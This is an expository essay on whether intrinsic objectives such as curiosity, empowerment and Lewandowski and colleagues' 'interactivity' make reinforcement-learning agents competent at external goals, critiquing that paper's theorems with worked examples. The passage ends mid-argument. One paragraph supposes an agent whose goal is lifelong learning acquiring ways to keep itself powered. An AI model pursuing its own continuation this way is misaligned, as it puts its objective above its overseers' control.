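# Whether maximising a self-referential intrinsic objective yields competence at external goals

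## Intrinsic objectives, external goals and competence

An intrinsic objective is a quantity that an agent maximises and that comes entirely from its own experience, predictions or actions, with no task reward from outside. Examples include how much the agent is learning and how well it predicts what it will see next. An external goal is one that somebody else specifies, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, have been giving agents intrinsic objectives since the early 1990s, often in the hope that the agents would also become good at external goals. The definition doesn't guarantee this, and the reasons for expecting it differ considerably in kind and strength.

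The hope that intrinsic objectives will produce competence at external goals predates artificial agents. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment on three groups of rats in a maze. All three groups ran hungry, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, one never did, and one found nothing until day 11. Each rat ran one trial a day. By day 12, one trial after the food appeared, the third group made so many fewer errors that it did as well as the group that had found food from the start, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the days without food in the maze but had not used that knowledge until they had a reason to, which psychologists call latent learning.

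The unfed rats also improved somewhat, so something other than food (getting out of the maze, perhaps) may have rewarded progress through it. That makes it hard to defend the strong conclusion that learning needs no reinforcement at all, but the experiment still supports a weaker one, that an animal can learn without any task reward and use what it has learned when a task arrives. The experiment is only partly analogous to an agent with an intrinsic objective. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Tolman considered this kind of learning unmotivated, something animals do all the time whatever their goals. The experimenters put the rats in the maze, whereas an agent with an intrinsic objective goes somewhere because of what it could learn there. The maze results don't show whether choosing where to go on that basis helps.

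Evidence that animals do choose this way had accumulated by the 1950s. Hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that earned them nothing. These results were hard to explain under the leading theory of the time, Clark Hull's, which traced all behaviour to bodily needs and held that relieving a need is what rewards. Some theorists responded by adding a curiosity drive, a manipulation drive and so on. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, objected that these would be strange drives, because no tissue lacks anything, no act of consumption ends them, and an animal in search of novelty seems to enjoy the drive's increase. He proposed a single motive, effectance, which fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". He argued that play and exploration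 exist because they build competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment.

White's proposal concerns animals, which have an evolutionary history that machines lack. On Barto's evolutionary reading, exploring feels rewarding to animals because what their ancestors learned by exploring helped them survive and breed. Over many generations, natural selection could remove urges that didn't help. So the link between play and competence in kittens is good evidence about the particular urges kittens have, but rather weak evidence about an arbitrary quantity that an engineer tells a robot to maximise.

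### Agents, rewards and returns

Suppose a delivery robot works in a house with a hall, kitchen and study in a row. In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the part of the robot that learns and picks actions. The *environment* is everything else, including, as Barto stresses, the robot's own battery and body. At each time step, the agent receives information about the current state and picks an action (left, right or stay). The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that links situations to actions. For example, part of the robot's policy might be "in the hall, go right".

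Let the reward be 1 when the robot enters the study with its parcel, which ends the job, and 0 at every other step. The agent's aim is to make the total of its future rewards, the *return*, as large as possible on average. Usually later rewards count for less, and the return is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts in the hall and goes straight to the study collects 0 on its first move and 1 on its second, for a return of 0.9. If it dawdles for one step first, the return falls to 0.81. To learn, in this framework, is to change the policy so that the expected return goes up. Some agents also learn a *world model*, a predictor of what follows from their actions, and plan with it.

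The example has so far assumed that the robot knows which room it is in. If it has only a camera, and the hall and the study are painted the same colour, one image fits two states. The right action then depends on how the robot got there, which the image does not show. This is *partial observability*, and it means the agent needs memory. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the usual formalism, which adds to the states a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

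### What makes an objective self-referential

The framework does not specify where the reward comes from. Whether a reward arises inside or outside the agent's body does not determine whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues class hunger as an extrinsic motivation, even though it arises inside the animal, because it steers the animal towards food. Curiosity is intrinsic but often needs an external object to trigger it. Barto concludes that there is no clear boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, only a continuum in how directly a rewarding activity affects evolutionary success.

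For artificial agents, a more usable test is whether two agents in the same situation can score differently. An objective is *self-referential* in this sense when they can because its value depends on the agent's own predictor, learning process or behaviour. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward, by contrast, as a static function of the environment that does not depend on what the agent has experienced there before. Entering the study with a parcel is worth 1 on the first delivery and 1 on the thousandth. If the reward is instead the error in the robot's prediction of its next camera image, which is one of the simplest forms of curiosity, a robot entering the kitchen for the first time scores high, while one making the same move for the hundredth time scores close to nothing.

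*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) discusses a reward of this sort as a formal version of White's effectance. Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel proposed the reward in 2020 and called it RIDE. It is the size of the change that an action makes in the agent's internal representation of the scene, divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has met the resulting state. If opening a door has the same effect each time, it yields half as much reward the fourth time as the first. Both quantities refer back to the agent, because the agent learned the representation and the count records the states it has visited.

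Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes what the more typical intrinsic motivations require. One component acquires knowledge, a mechanism measures how much that component knows or how fast its knowledge is changing, and the measurement guides behaviour or learning, in the same component or a different one. The reward for learning a particular fact therefore disappears for good unless the agent forgets it, whereas hunger returns after it has been satisfied. Psych Web's *Competence Motivation* describes competence motives as never really satisfied, which is consistent with Baldassarre's description if there is always more to learn.

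A reward that shrinks as the agent learns violates the textbook assumption of a fixed reward function. Including the contents of the agent's memory in the state makes the function fixed again, much as Barto splits the state into an internal and an external component. But the state space then becomes enormous, because it has to include everything the agent might know.

Engineers often add intrinsic and external rewards together, which Aubret and colleagues write as $r = \alpha r_{int} + \beta r_{ext}$, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $\beta$ is above zero, the intrinsic reward mostly helps the agent explore as it learns a task it has already been given. The harder question is whether an intrinsic objective yields competence by itself, when $\beta$ is zero throughout training.

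### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic objectives measure information, and two definitions cover most of what they need. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it. For an outcome $X$ whose possible values have probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. Take a lamp that is either on or off. If both are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. If the lamp is on nine times out of ten, it is about 0.47 bits, and if the lamp is always on, it is zero.

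*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the average entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose a robot sets a two-way switch next to the lamp at random, with each position equally likely. If the lamp always matches the switch, knowing the switch's position leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is zero. If the lamp matches the switch nine times out of ten, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The measure is symmetric, so the lamp carries as much information about the switch as the switch does about the lamp.

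A curious robot might earn reward for finding out how the lamp's switch works, and would then have no further reason to touch it. Empowerment, by contrast, is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations, and it stays at 1 bit while the robot is beside a working switch. It does not fit neatly among self-referential objectives. Baldassarre places it outside the mechanisms that measure knowledge, and two robots with identical motors beside the same switch have the same empowerment, whatever each has learned. It becomes self-referential only when each robot has to estimate it with its own model of the lamp. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines another objective, interactivity, by the lengths of programs instead of by probabilities. Interactivity is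 high when an agent's future behaviour is complex and yet predictable from its past.

### Three senses of competence

"Competence" is at least as ambiguous as "intrinsic". Lintunen and colleagues adopt four facets of it that earlier researchers found conflated in the psychological literature: noticing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, doing well at an intended task, and gaining in skill. A toddler banging a spoon on a table has a lot of the first kind of competence. The ability to reach external goals is closest to the third, except that someone else chooses the task. An agent could score very well on the first facet and still be very bad at reaching external goals.

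The ability to reach external goals can mean three things. An agent has *zero-shot* competence if it can reach a newly specified goal without further training. It has competence *after adaptation* if it can reach the goal after some training on the task. It has the *capacity* for a goal if its memory and computation would suffice given suitable training, even if it never receives that training.

An agent's current competence and its capacity to learn can each exist without the other. A delivery robot that has thoroughly explored the three rooms of a house can plan a route to any of them. If its memory holds only one small map, however, no amount of training will make it competent in an office block, because the larger map will not fit. A new robot with a thousand times the memory could store maps of both buildings, but its memory is empty, so it cannot yet find the kitchen. A third robot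 would be competent only after adaptation. It has learned to open doors and steer round furniture but has no map, and a few supervised trips would make it a good courier in either building.

Proving one of these therefore leaves the others open, and experiments differ in which they measure. Baldassarre describes a general two-phase design in which the agent first acquires knowledge and skills without external goals or rewards, then faces tasks it has not seen. In the REAL robotics competition, for example, a simulated arm with a camera and a gripper plays freely with some objects, and the organisers then ask it to recreate particular arrangements of them. What such an experiment measures depends heavily on what the second phase permits. The benchmark URLB, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes it, lets agents train without reward and then fine-tune with the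 task reward on twelve simulated control tasks, so its scores measure adaptation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares 24 intrinsic objectives under a stricter rule. Exploration supplies the data for a world model, and the agent collects no further experience for the task. This is closer to zero-shot, though the agent still has to work out a policy inside its model.

Even the rats are hard to classify. One could count the food on day 11 as a single training trial, which makes day 12 a case of very fast adaptation. Or one could say that the rats merely learned from the food what the goal was, and then reached it at the first attempt. Capacity is even harder to test, because an agent that succeeds must have had the capacity, but one that fails may only have been badly trained.

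### Two claims about how competence arises

People who expect intrinsic objectives to yield competence may be making either of two claims. The first, about training, is that a learning process that optimises an agent for an intrinsic objective will make it competent at external goals. The second, about motives, is that an already capable agent whose final goal is an intrinsic objective will acquire further competence as a means to that goal.

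The training claim does not require the agent to have foresight. The delivery robot earns reward for its prediction errors, wanders into every room to collect them, and ends up with a map as a by-product. White explains play in a similar way, and the two-phase experiments test the claim directly. It would fail if agents with intrinsic training did no better on the later tasks than agents without it. Its supporters disagree about which objective to use. Barto holds that prediction is useful only because it helps with control, so the best intrinsic rewards favour reusable skills. For example, people cannot change the weather, but a forecast helps them decide whether to carry an umbrella. He contrasts this with the view of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, that the purpose of intrinsic motivation is to build a better model of the world, and he leaves the dispute open.

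The claim about motives applies only to agents that can look ahead. A robot whose final goal is to go on learning for decades, and which can reason about what this would take, may notice that a flat battery would end all learning, and so study how to recharge or how to earn the electricity. Two-phase experiments with simple agents do not test the claim, because those agents do not reason about decades. The claim also cannot explain how agents first become competent, because it applies only to agents that already have considerable competence. It could fail even for a very able agent if there were an easy way to score well on the objective without wider ability. Where the claim holds, the agent becomes competent at whatever its goal requires, so the robot might become very good at keeping itself charged without ever learning to deliver a parcel.

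## How interactivity is defined, bounded and maximised

Lewandowski and colleagues designed interactivity for agents that never finish learning. They wanted a problem in which it is always a mistake for an agent to stop learning, however large it becomes. In much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent can stop once it finds a policy good enough to keep. A claim about the size of agents relative to the world motivated their paper, a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025.

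### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis is that on many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Khurram Javed set it out in a talk in March 2023, summarised by the Alberta institute Amii (2023). Suppose a delivery robot whose memory holds one small map has to work across a whole city. It can learn a new district only by overwriting the last one, so when it returns to the old district, the streets are new to it again. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that to such an agent the world seems to keep changing even if it doesn't. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the skill the agent needs as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

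Researchers can create this situation artificially by capping the agent's memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps are ad hoc and rule out making the agent bigger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead make the agent part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) had already concluded that an agent contained in its environment must be smaller than the environment, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

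However, an agent that is smaller than the world doesn't necessarily have to keep learning. A noughts-and-crosses player is much smaller than the universe and can still memorise perfect play. The task must also exceed the agent's capacity, and in this construction that is due more to the objective than to the embedding.

### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life as their example of an environment that can contain an agent. It is an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The same rule applies everywhere, and it is local: a cell's next state depends only on the three-by-three block around it, and its state two steps ahead depends only on the five-by-five block. The Game of Life is also computationally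 universal, which means that for any algorithm, some starting arrangement of cells will carry it out. Lewandowski and colleagues call environments with both properties "universal-local". They use the Game of Life only to show that such environments exist, and don't suggest programming an agent in it.

An agent in such an environment is a finite patch of cells. Some of the cells hold its current input $x$, some its output $y$, and the rest its internal state $\theta$. A function $\pi$ gives the output from the input and the internal state, and a function $u$ gives the next internal state. In reinforcement learning terms, the inputs are observations, the outputs are actions, $\pi$ is the policy, and $u$ is the learning rule. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the surroundings can affect the internal state only through the inputs, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable problem.

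The patch is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Ten cells have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, so an agent with ten internal cells and no fresh input must return to an earlier configuration within 1,024 steps, and it then repeats itself forever. The limit on how long a pattern the agent can produce unaided is its capacity. The paper is somewhat loose about units, but capacity can be counted in bits, as the length of a full description of the agent's rules and current state.

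### Complexity with and without the past

The *algorithmic complexity* of a string, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and halts. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$ as input. Changing the programming language changes these values by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. A thousand zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A thousand coin flips almost always have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than thousand-bit strings. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

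Lewandowski and colleagues apply this to an agent's behaviour, by which they mean its inputs and outputs together, $b_t = (x_t, y_t)$. Interactivity over a horizon of $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

or the complexity of the future minus the complexity that remains once the past is known. Three simple cases, in which the behaviour is a string of bits and both past and future are 1,000 bits long, give very different results.

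| Past | Future | $K$(future) | $K$(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | More zeros | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Coin flips | New coin flips | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Near 0 |
| Coin flips | The same flips again | About 1,000 | Near 0 | About 1,000 |

*Two heads are better than two tapes* states that any long part of an incompressible string stays nearly incompressible even given the rest, and the middle row relies on this. The bottom row scores high because the future is hard to describe from scratch but trivial to describe given the past, which it repeats. An agent that outputs successive digits of π looks random, but a short program generates its behaviour, so both terms are small and interactivity is close to zero.

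Interactivity as defined is a known quantity, the *algorithmic mutual information* between past and future. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* recounts Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin's proof that the information one string holds about another is the same in both directions, up to a term that grows only logarithmically. Lewandowski and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't support their claim that, unlike measures based on probabilities, interactivity is asymmetric. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents a further result, that the algorithmic measure is close, on average, to the mutual information of probability theory when the source of the strings is simple to describe. The algorithmic measure also applies to a single history, with no need to specify what else might have happened, so it suits an agent that lives only once.

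### How capacity limits interactivity

Theorem 1 places the highest interactivity that an agent of capacity $C$ can reach between two limits:

$$\alpha C - O(1) < \max \mathbb{I}_T \le C + O(1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1 and $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on the agent.

Interactivity cannot exceed the complexity of the future behaviour, since the formula only subtracts from that complexity. If the agent generates the behaviour, a program can reproduce it by simulating the agent. The program needs the agent's rules, its current state and the number of steps to run, which together take roughly $C$ bits, so interactivity is also limited to roughly $C$ bits.

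The upper limit fails as stated because the definition of behaviour includes inputs, which the agent does not generate. For example, a device with no memory could copy each input to its output while a screen shows it a million random bits and then the same million again. The device's future behaviour during the second showing has a complexity of about a million bits, but close to zero given the past. Its interactivity is therefore about a million bits, even though it has almost no capacity.

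One can repair the bound with the chain rule for algorithmic complexity, a standard identity listed in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Up to small terms, the complexity of inputs and outputs together equals the complexity of the inputs plus that of the outputs given the inputs. The agent's capacity limits only that conditional complexity. The correct bound is therefore capacity plus the complexity of the inputs, which can be arbitrarily large in a rich enough world. The original bound does hold for an agent that observes only its own actions, which is the kind of agent Lewandowski and colleagues use in their experiment.

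For the lower limit, they describe an agent that divides its capacity in two. It uses one part to store some of its history and the other to simulate a smaller agent, run through every possible future of length $T$, and pick the next output that makes the future complex overall but simple given the stored history. They say a small enough $\alpha$ makes this feasible. That is doubtful, because they also say that an exhaustive search for an automaton's algorithmic complexity takes more resources than the automaton has.

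A much simpler machine is enough to establish the lower limit. It stores a fixed string of $m$ random bits and outputs it repeatedly. After the first pass, the next repetition has a complexity of about $m$ bits on its own, but almost none given the past. The machine uses all its memory for the string, except for a counter that tracks its position, so its interactivity is close to the maximum that any agent of its size could reach without inputs.

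That rescue is awkward for how Lewandowski and colleagues interpret the measure. Their *interactivity thesis* is that "interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour". They call it a thesis because they consider it speculative and philosophical, and they later extend it to a conjecture about learning to maximise rewards. They argue that if an agent has low interactivity, its behaviour is either simple, which leaves it few ways to adapt, or complex but not predictable from its past, in which case experience isn't shaping what it does. If this is right, low interactivity implies limited adaptability. But for interactivity to measure adaptability, high interactivity must also imply high adaptability, and the music box scores near the maximum without adapting to anything.

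### A score that an agent can compute

No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, so an agent cannot maximise interactivity directly. Lewandowski and colleagues replace program length with prediction error. They give the agent a predictor of its own behaviour and compare two copies of the predictor over the next few steps, one frozen and one that keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.

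For example, a signal might start at 0 and rise to 1, 2 and 3, with a predictor that stores a single number. The learning copy of the predictor replaces that number with each new value, while the frozen copy keeps predicting 0. The frozen copy's squared errors are 1, 4 and 9. The learning copy predicts 0, 1 and 2, so its squared errors are 1, 1 and 1. The score is the difference between the totals, 14 − 3 = 11. If the signal had stayed at 0, neither copy would have made an error, and the score would have been zero. If it had jumped at random between 1 and −1, each copy would have averaged a squared error of 2 per step, so the score would have averaged zero. In these cases the computable score agrees with the ideal definition, because it is zero for a constant signal, averages zero for noise, and is well above zero for change that can be learned.

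The score also depends on the size of the changes, which does not matter when one counts program lengths. A drift of 2 per step would give squared errors of 4, 16 and 36 against 4, 4 and 4, so the score would be 56 − 12 = 44. An agent could therefore raise its score without limit by making larger and larger movements. Lewandowski and colleagues prevent this in their experiment by normalising the actions to a bounded range.

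Their actual predictor, $v$, looks further ahead than one step. It estimates the discounted sum of all the behaviour to come, in the same way that a return sums future rewards. The agent can't wait for the whole sum to arrive, so it uses the *temporal-difference error*, which checks each prediction against the next observation plus the prediction that follows it:

$$\delta_s(\theta) = \left[\,b_s + \gamma\, v(b_s;\theta)\,\right] - v(b_{s-1};\theta)$$

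Here $s$ is the time step and $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters, and with $\gamma = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction error of the drifting signal. The score is then

$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T \approx \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+T-1}\left[\delta_s(\theta_{t-1})^2 - \delta_s(\theta_{s-1})^2\right]$$

with the frozen parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ in one term and the continually updated ones in the other.

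To improve its policy, the agent uses a model to roll out a short sequence of actions, computes the score over that sequence, and adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the score. The score depends on how the predictor will learn during the sequence, so the adjustment has to account for that learning, using a technique called *meta-gradients*. The agent therefore looks for behaviour that its current predictor would get wrong but could learn to predict during the sequence.

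The computable score measures a different quantity from the ideal one, not just an approximation of it. The definition compares a describer who knows the past with one who knows nothing, whereas the frozen copy in the computable version has already learned from the past. The computable score therefore measures how much the agent still has to learn over the next few steps, and leaves out how much of its future depends on what it has done before. Under the definition, the music box scores near the maximum for ever. Under the computable score, a predictor able to represent the tune would eventually learn it, both copies would then make the same predictions, and the score would fall to zero. The interactivity thesis is more plausible for the computable version, at least as a claim about learning by that particular predictor.

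### Whether an agent must keep learning

In Theorem 2, Lewandowski and colleagues claim that an agent that maximises the computable score is limited by its finite capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. Kumar and colleagues had earlier proposed these two properties as requirements for a simulator of a big world, and the theorem is meant to show that interactivity meets both.

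The proof that stopping lowers the score considers the predictor and the policy separately. If the predictor stops updating, the learning copy is identical to the frozen copy, their errors cancel, and the score is exactly zero. This is true by construction, because the objective rewards learning. It doesn't depend on the world being big, and would hold even in a three-room house that the agent had completely mastered.

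The claim about the policy has more substance. If the policy stops changing, the agent's actions follow a fixed rule, and Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the predictor could then converge on that rule and gain nothing from further learning. But convergence is not guaranteed, because a fixed rule can generate very complicated sequences that a simple predictor may never fit permanently. A predictor that kept adjusting might then outperform a frozen copy of itself indefinitely, and the agent would keep scoring without changing its policy. The argument works when the predictor is powerful enough to fit the policy's behaviour, but the theorem does not require this.

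The argument also has a version for finite automata, where an agent that stops learning is one whose internal state no longer changes. Specifying an automaton with $n$ states means listing the next state for every combination of state and input, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ bits for each possible input. If the state never changes, only the response to each input has to be listed, so the description is shorter and the upper limit on interactivity is lower. This proves that stopping is worse only if the learning agent can exceed the reduced limit, so the argument depends on the lower limit in Theorem 1. The problem with inputs also remains, since the copying device had no changing state and still scored a million bits. And "learning" here covers any change of state, including a music box moving on to its next note. The automaton argument therefore supports the claim that memory is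 useful for interactivity, which is weaker than the claim that an agent has to keep acquiring knowledge.

The objective can still be useful as a test. An algorithm that stops adapting scores zero on it, which is a good reason to use it to compare how well learning algorithms keep adapting. Designers of such tests usually have to change the task by hand, whereas here the agent creates the changes itself. But the theorem isn't independent evidence that big worlds require continual learning.

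### The experiment

Lewandowski and colleagues tried the objective in a setting with no external environment. The agent observes only its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and its policy maps that list to the next action. At every time step, the policy rolls out a sequence of ten actions. The frozen and learning copies of the predictor each accumulate errors over this sequence, and the policy takes one training step to widen the difference between the two totals. The agent then performs one real action, and the real predictor takes one training step. The predictor is always linear. The policies are neural networks of up to four layers, either purely linear or with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

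The deep linear policies sustained their interactivity. Their actions oscillated in a changing pattern that a fixed linear predictor could predict briefly, but only a predictor that kept learning could predict for long. The ReLU policies collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Wider linear networks did slightly better than narrow ones, and deeper networks did much better than shallow ones and oscillated more.

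A ReLU network can do everything a linear network of half its width does, because a pair of ReLU units can pass any number through unchanged. The failure must therefore lie in training. Lewandowski and colleagues relate it to *loss of plasticity*, the tendency of neural networks to become worse at learning after long training on changing data. Linear networks seem to avoid this problem.

Stacked linear layers amount to a single linear function, so the extra layers add parameters but hardly anything to what the policy can express. They do affect how quickly training can change that function, which is how Lewandowski and colleagues explain the benefit of depth. "Capacity" in the experiment therefore mostly means speed of change, and the results give little evidence about capacity in the sense of Theorem 1, which is a limit on the behaviours an agent can produce.

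Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their test was narrow. Training traces the effects of ten successive steps through four layers, so the networks behave as if they had 40 layers, and the resulting instability could explain part of the gap between linear and ReLU policies. The computation required grows with the horizon and with the square of the depth, which makes larger tests difficult to run. It is also difficult to compare algorithms fairly, because the usual practice of freezing an agent to evaluate it makes no sense when the score depends on continued learning, and the usual ways of tuning an algorithm's settings may not suit long runs. The plots have error bars, but the paper reports no significance tests. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that approximations to meta-gradients that need less computation would help. They did not measure interactivity in an external environment,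 where the agent would also need to learn a model of its surroundings.

### The dark room

Free-energy minimisation, a theory of brain function developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from nearly the opposite aim. On this theory, an organism maintains a model of what causes its sensations and acts to keep those sensations as unsurprising as possible. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses a puzzle raised by critics, which is why animals don't look for a dark, unchanging chamber and stay there, since it would hold no surprises.

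Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that hunger isn't enough to explain why somebody motivated only by avoiding surprise would leave a dark room. A person lying there could predict growing hunger, so the theory has to explain why predictable hunger should matter. Friston's answer is that the room is itself surprising, because animals expect not to spend their lives in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone grant that this gets the animal out, but they worry that the same reasoning would explain anything. People dance, on this account, because they predict that they won't stay still. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, defend the approach by saying more about where the expectations come from. Some, such as those about the body's basic needs, are innate and carry great weight, while others come from habit or from other people.

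Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue instead that an agent has to minimise surprise over the long run. To do that it must find out about the world, even if this means more surprise now, and *expected free energy* includes a term that rewards gaining information. They concede that the details may not account for rollercoasters or poetry. Some implementations also fail to explore by default. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that, with the conventional formula and no goal to pursue, would stay wherever it expected to learn least. Adjusting a parameter made the agent favour actions with a higher expected information gain.

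Interactivity discourages idleness without such a remedy. An agent that sits still in an unchanging room behaves simply, so there is no complexity to predict from its past, and its interactivity is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues draw this contrast, and they are right about idleness.

But the behaviour that counts includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can supply the complexity itself. Seeking outside input might still increase interactivity, since learnable inputs can raise the ideal measure above what the agent's own capacity allows, but the objective doesn't require it. An interactivity-maximiser in a dark room could stay there and wave its arm in patterns that its predictor was always just learning to follow, much as the deep linear policies did something similar with no external world.

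## Whether sustaining interactivity shows a capacity for other goals

Lewandowski and colleagues think that behaviour with no apparent further purpose, such as an agent waving its arm in a dark room, may be a sign of a more general ability. At the end of their paper they speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity "possesses the capacity to learn any behaviour with equal or lower interactivity". They explicitly include behaviours that maximise the expected return. If they are right, one could find out that an agent has the capacity for many external goals without setting it any.

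The speculation is about capacity, not about zero-shot competence or competence after adaptation. Lewandowski and colleagues offer it as a refinement of their interactivity thesis and don't argue for it in detail, but their theorems suggest an argument with four premises:

1. An agent that sustains $I$ bits of interactivity has a capacity of at least about $I$ bits.
2. A behaviour with at most $I$ bits of interactivity needs a capacity of at most about $I$ bits.
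3. An agent with enough bits of capacity for a behaviour can produce that behaviour.
4. An agent that can produce a behaviour can learn it.

The inference from interactivity to capacity depends on the upper limit in Theorem 1. That limit holds for an agent that observes only its own actions, but the copying device showed that it does not hold for one with outside inputs. The other three premises have problems even without an environment.

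### Demanding behaviour with low interactivity

An agent's interactivity can be low because its behaviour is simple or because its behaviour is complex and unpredictable, which can take a lot of capacity. Suppose a robot has to stand still for 1,000 steps, enter an access code of 1,000 random bits, and then stand still forever. It enters the code only once, so nothing in its past ever helps to describe its future, and its interactivity stays near zero throughout, even though it has to store 1,000 bits.

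A music box that plays a tune of 100 random bits sustains about 100 bits of interactivity, far more than the robot with the code. If the speculation were true, a machine with as much memory as the music box could learn to enter the code. It could not, because the code is ten times too long to fit in that memory.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* uses the example of rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy is to play each move at random a third of the time. A random move carries $\log_2 3$ or about 1.585 bits, so 1,000 moves have a complexity of about 1,585 bits, none of it predictable from earlier moves. A player with a die can do this with almost no memory. If the player instead stored a list of 1,000 random moves and repeated it, its interactivity would rise to about 1,585 bits, but any opponent who remembered the list could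 win every round. The table below gives approximate figures in bits for the next 1,000 steps, starting when the robot begins its code. For the game, it counts only the player's own moves.

| Behaviour | $K$(future) | $K$(future given past) | Interactivity | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a 100-bit tune | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Entering a 1,000-bit code once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
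| Playing 1,000 moves with a die | 1,585 | 1,585 | 0 | Almost none |
| Repeating a list of 1,000 moves | 1,585 | 0 | 1,585 | 1,585 |

Even algorithmically simple behaviour can be out of an agent's reach, because algorithmic complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search in time to make a move. If the opponent is also a short program, the whole game has a short description, perhaps ten thousand bits, and its interactivity can't be much higher than that. A memory chip that repeats twenty thousand random bits has higher interactivity, although it couldn't carry out the search either.

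Using the computable score instead makes the problem worse. If a behaviour is far too complicated for an agent's predictor to learn, the learning copy of the predictor does no better than the frozen one, and the score is about zero. The speculation would then imply that the agent is capable of the behaviour because its predictor can't learn it.

Replacing "equal or lower interactivity" with "needs no more capacity" would avoid these counterexamples, but the speculation would lose much of its appeal. Someone would have to work out how much capacity each external goal needs, and interactivity would not help with that.

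### Capacity for one kind of task

The repaired version still treats capacity as a single quantity that an agent can apply to any goal. The networks in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment illustrate why this is wrong.

In one example task, the agent sees two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product. The inputs repeat in a fixed four-step cycle, and the agent also sees its last answer.

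| Step | Inputs | Last answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1, −1 | −1 | 1 |

The inputs and answers for one cycle take 12 bits to write out, and a short loop can repeat them for ever, so this behaviour has very low interactivity. But the deep linear policies, which sustained the most interactivity in the experiment, can't produce it from these observations while their weights stay fixed. Without biases, which are constants added to a layer's output, such a policy multiplies its input by a single matrix, $W$, and then divides the result by its root mean square. Reversing the sign of every input therefore reverses the sign of every output:

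$$f(x)=\frac{Wx}{\mathrm{rms}(Wx)} \qquad f(-x)=\frac{-Wx}{\mathrm{rms}(Wx)}=-f(x)$$

A function is *odd* if negating its input negates its output. The policy's entire input at step 4 is the negative of its input at step 1, but the correct answer is 1 both times, so an odd function that gets step 1 right must get step 4 wrong.

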